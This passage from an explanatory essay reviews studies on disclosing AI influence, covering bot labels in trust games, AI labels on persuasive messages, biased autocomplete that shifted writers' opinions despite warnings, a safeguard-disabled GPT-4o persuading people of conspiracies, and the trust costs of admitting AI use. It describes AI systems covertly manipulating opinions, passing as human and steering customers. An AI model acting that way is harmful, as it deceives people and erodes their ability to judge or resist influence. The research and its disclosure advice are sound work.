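|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Players who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Players who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Players who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Naming the same planet as the partner | Players who picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Dividing 10 units, if the partner accepts the split | Average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |

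In the stag hunt, this caution was a mistake because ChatGPT always cooperated. A player who cooperated too would get eight units, and one who didn't would get five. But in the trust game, people were right to be wary, because ChatGPT tended to return little of the money they sent it. A label that lowers trust is useful in cases like this.

The experiment may exaggerate the difference between the two columns. Players made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT side by side, which could encourage them to treat the two partners differently. They also got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn that ChatGPT was often generous.

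In another version, players knew that their partner could let ChatGPT decide, but not whether the partner had done so. They behaved as if they were dealing with a human, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often. Partners used it for 41% of their decisions, compared with 38% when the other player would find out.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. They suggest that people might instead agree to a general policy, much as orchestras agree to hold auditions behind a screen. A website could, for example, tell its members that some partners are bots without saying which ones. Dvorak and colleagues' findings suggest that such a notice might not reduce cooperation much, at least in short games between strangers.

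Not telling people that they are dealing with a bot would suit a game better than a therapy service. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Asia that people should have a right to know in most situations, and at a minimum where dealing with a bot could cause material or psychological harm.

### Labels on arguments

Labels seem to matter much less when an AI is making an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans, showing them a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing.

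Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely that the label reduced the effect by more than 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the total. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed that an AI was the author, so they hadn't simply overlooked it, as many people do with labels on advertisements.

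The test conditions were fairly favorable to the AI. The label called it an expert, few readers would have had firm views on the policies, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in its messages. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, and a statistic about drug prices is equally useful whoever found it. A story about surviving cancer loses its force if a machine made it up, and Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to weaken such personal appeals more. They also found that older people responded less to the AI label than to the human one, but this was one of several subgroup tests and only narrowly significant.

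The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes two similar American bills from 2023 that never passed. Readers may want such labels simply to know who wrote something, but the labels probably won't protect them much from persuasion.

In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a campaign's chatbot. Telling them that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade reduced its effect by 6.8 points (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). That is a substantial reduction if the scale is similar to the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters, where the AI's total effect was about 13 points.

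People who saw this notice thought of more counterarguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative and found the chatbot colder. They didn't end the conversation early, and there was no sign that the notice worked only on people who already opposed the policy. These results fit Friestad and Wright's theory that people defend themselves once they recognise an attempt to persuade them.

The notice also made people think less of the campaign behind the chatbot, though a plain AI label did not. An honest campaign that used the notice would therefore lose influence and goodwill that a quiet campaign would keep unless somebody exposed it. Voluntary notices are thus least likely to appear on the chatbots that most need them.

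Knowing that a chatbot will try to persuade them doesn't make people immune. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the chatbot's aim, and it still shifted their preferences.

### Warnings that made no difference

Some influence seems to persist despite a direct warning. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The researchers built a writing program that suggested phrases of about 24 words to continue a sentence, which the writer could accept by pressing the tab key.

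In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some used a program whose writing suggestions favoured the tests, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had less effect.

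In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, having given their opinions weeks earlier. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the program's suggestions leaned left on two topics and right on the other two, and participants moved towards the program's position either way.

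The researchers told some people before they started that the program was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected the warnings to work. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". The experiment may have missed a small benefit because it divided its participants among several groups and topics.

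Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the program had influenced them. People who don't think they were influenced have no reason to correct for the bias. They may also have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, or adjusted their opinions to match it. A warning about the program doesn't change an essay that the writer regards as her own. This second explanation works less well for people who rejected every suggestion, unless the suggestions also affected what they typed themselves. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion to have any effect.

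In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies of pop-up warnings that appeared when people saw political advertisements tailored to their personalities. Even with the warnings, the tailored versions remained more persuasive than the others.

### Correcting a belief afterwards

An explanation afterwards can work when there is something specific to correct. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed Costello and colleagues' method. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards disabled to argue for a conspiracy theory, and people's belief in it rose by about 13 points. After a corrective debriefing, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation.

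That is a much better result than debriefing achieved in the writing experiment, probably because people can stop believing a false story once they learn it is false. But nobody can tell someone who has just written an essay about the death penalty which of her opinions came from the program, and there may be no false claim to correct.

The conspiracy result may somewhat overstate how well the debriefing worked. The researchers had just told participants what was wrong with the theory, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also measured belief soon after the debriefing, and the old belief might have returned later. Even so, the result is good evidence that a careful debriefing can repair at least some of the damage. Without the debriefing, participants would have had little reason to look for a correction, because talking to the model had improved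 their opinion of it.

Disclosure can also lower trust in AI generally, as it did in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. This is harmful if people then avoid a useful therapy program, but it may help if they become more careful with the next shopping assistant.

### Nudges in plain sight

Most of the evidence suggests that telling people about a nudge does not weaken it. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level, for example, could explain why and probably sell no less of it. *Defaults at Work* cites several studies in which researchers told people that a nudge was present, how it worked or what it was for. None of this significantly weakened the nudge, and people felt no less free or satisfied with their choice. People often assume the opposite, that nudges work only "in the dark", a claim that *Nudgeability* reviews.

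Openness can even make people more willing to accept a default. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent by choice* that people were more likely to go along with an online default when its designers volunteered an explanation. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, shoppers were considerably more willing to accept a grocery cart filled by default with climate-friendly products when they knew about the default.

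These nudges mostly push people towards things they don't mind doing. A shopper who wants to eat well loses nothing by learning that the default is healthy, and changing it would take effort. A voter who learns that a chatbot is designed to change her mind about immigration has a position to defend. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's decision depends heavily on what she expects her partner to do next, and learning that the partner is a bot changes that expectation. The source of an argument about drug imports matters much less, because readers can judge the argument itself.

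The wording of the disclosure probably matters too. Gallegos and colleagues told readers about an "expert AI model", while Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told players about a "bot". Because the tasks differed, comparing the studies can't show how much the wording contributed. Researchers would need to try both labels in the same game.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) does vary the wording within one task. Its participants read political and lifestyle news with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only some of the notices lowered trust. About two thirds of readers preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line still wanted to be able to see the details. A company that provides the detailed notice most readers prefer might therefore lose some readers' trust.

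### Admitting it or being found out

In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments, all of which found that people and companies who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that she graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

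Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. Trust also fell among people who used AI often, though it fell less among those with a favourable view of technology.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann offer an explanation. Suppose a manager says she used ChatGPT to choose which job applicants to interview. Her colleagues may think that people don't normally hire this way, that she is avoiding work, and that the decision doesn't reflect her own judgement, even if they don't believe ChatGPT chose badly.

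Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI, which is the most direct evidence that being found out is worse than owning up. But a person who keeps quiet may never be found out. If admitting it lowers trust by 16% and exposure would lower it by 24%, a number invented for this example, then keeping quiet lowers trust less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds.

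A company that cares only about its reputation might reasonably risk secrecy, though stricter enforcement would make that less attractive. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* suggests that the threat of exposure can persuade people to follow a disclosure policy, for instance if their employer uses AI detectors. It also notes that the loss of trust from admitting AI use might fade as the technology becomes more common.

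Researchers have measured the effects of disclosing AI influence far better than the effects of being caught hiding it. They know roughly how much less people cooperate with a bot when they can identify it, and how much less persuasive a campaign is when it discloses its aim. Schilke and Reimann did measure the effects of exposure, but only for fairly ordinary uses of AI. No experiment cited here measures what a company loses when a journalist reveals that its chatbot has steered customers for years. The Reddit experiment, which ended in legal demands and an unpublished paper, suggests that the damage can be much greater than a drop of a few points on a trust scale.

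Both calculations also leave out the people who were influenced. A customer who never learns why a chatbot recommended an expensive hotel keeps her trust in the company but has lost money. She can't object to the influence or avoid it next time. This is the better reason to tell her, even where honesty hurts the company more than secrecy.

### What to do with a finding

A team that finds its system can influence people has to decide how to test it further and what to tell the public. Much of the research suggests that researchers can obtain consent without spoiling a test. Gallegos and colleagues told participants they were taking part in a public opinion survey and obtained their informed consent. Afterward, they revealed the study's purpose and who had really written the messages. Stanford University's review board had approved the plan.

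A company can do something similar with a reminder app by telling a patient, when she signs up, that a program will try different messages to get her to take her pills and will learn from whether she takes them. This gives her a specific aim to accept or refuse, unlike a sentence about "improving our services" in a long list of terms. If the company expects users to refuse once they understand the aim, that suggests the product may not serve them. The evidence on nudges suggests that the reminders would probably still work after this disclosure.

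Independent reviewers should see the plan before the test begins and be able to stop the test. They can ask whether the researchers need to deceive anyone, who might be unusually vulnerable, and what result would end the test early. Dvorak and colleagues argue that transparency rules need support from measures such as rigorous independent testing, which could increase public trust. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether people trust a system more knowing that outsiders have examined it.

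The debriefing should be specific, because a general admission of bias didn't help the people who used the writing program. If a shopping chatbot has favoured certain products, the company can tell each customer which recommendations were affected, what the chatbot left out and how to return the goods. If a chatbot has influenced a user's opinion, the company can show the user the strongest arguments they didn't see. This may not restore their old opinion, but it gives them a fair chance to reconsider.

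When the team announces its result, it should report the size of the effect and what would have happened otherwise. Dezfouli and colleagues could describe their first game this way: "In a game played for pennies, people chose our target 70% of the time, when we would have expected about 50%. We don't know whether the preference lasted or whether the method would work on larger decisions." That is less exciting than what Dezfouli told CSIRO, but it gives readers a much better idea of what to worry about.

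A finding of no effect needs the same care. Gallegos and colleagues planned for at least 1,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the AI and human labels. They acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller difference, and that Americans' reactions in 2024 may not last. A company that left out such details could test its chatbot on very few people, find no significant effect and claim that the chatbot doesn't influence anyone.

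People also need a way to opt out without losing the service. A patient who doesn't want a program experimenting on her could get the same reminder every morning instead. But the company shouldn't use these patients as its comparison group, because people who opt out may differ from those who stay. To find out what the learning program adds, the company would have to ask for volunteers and give a random half of them the fixed reminder.
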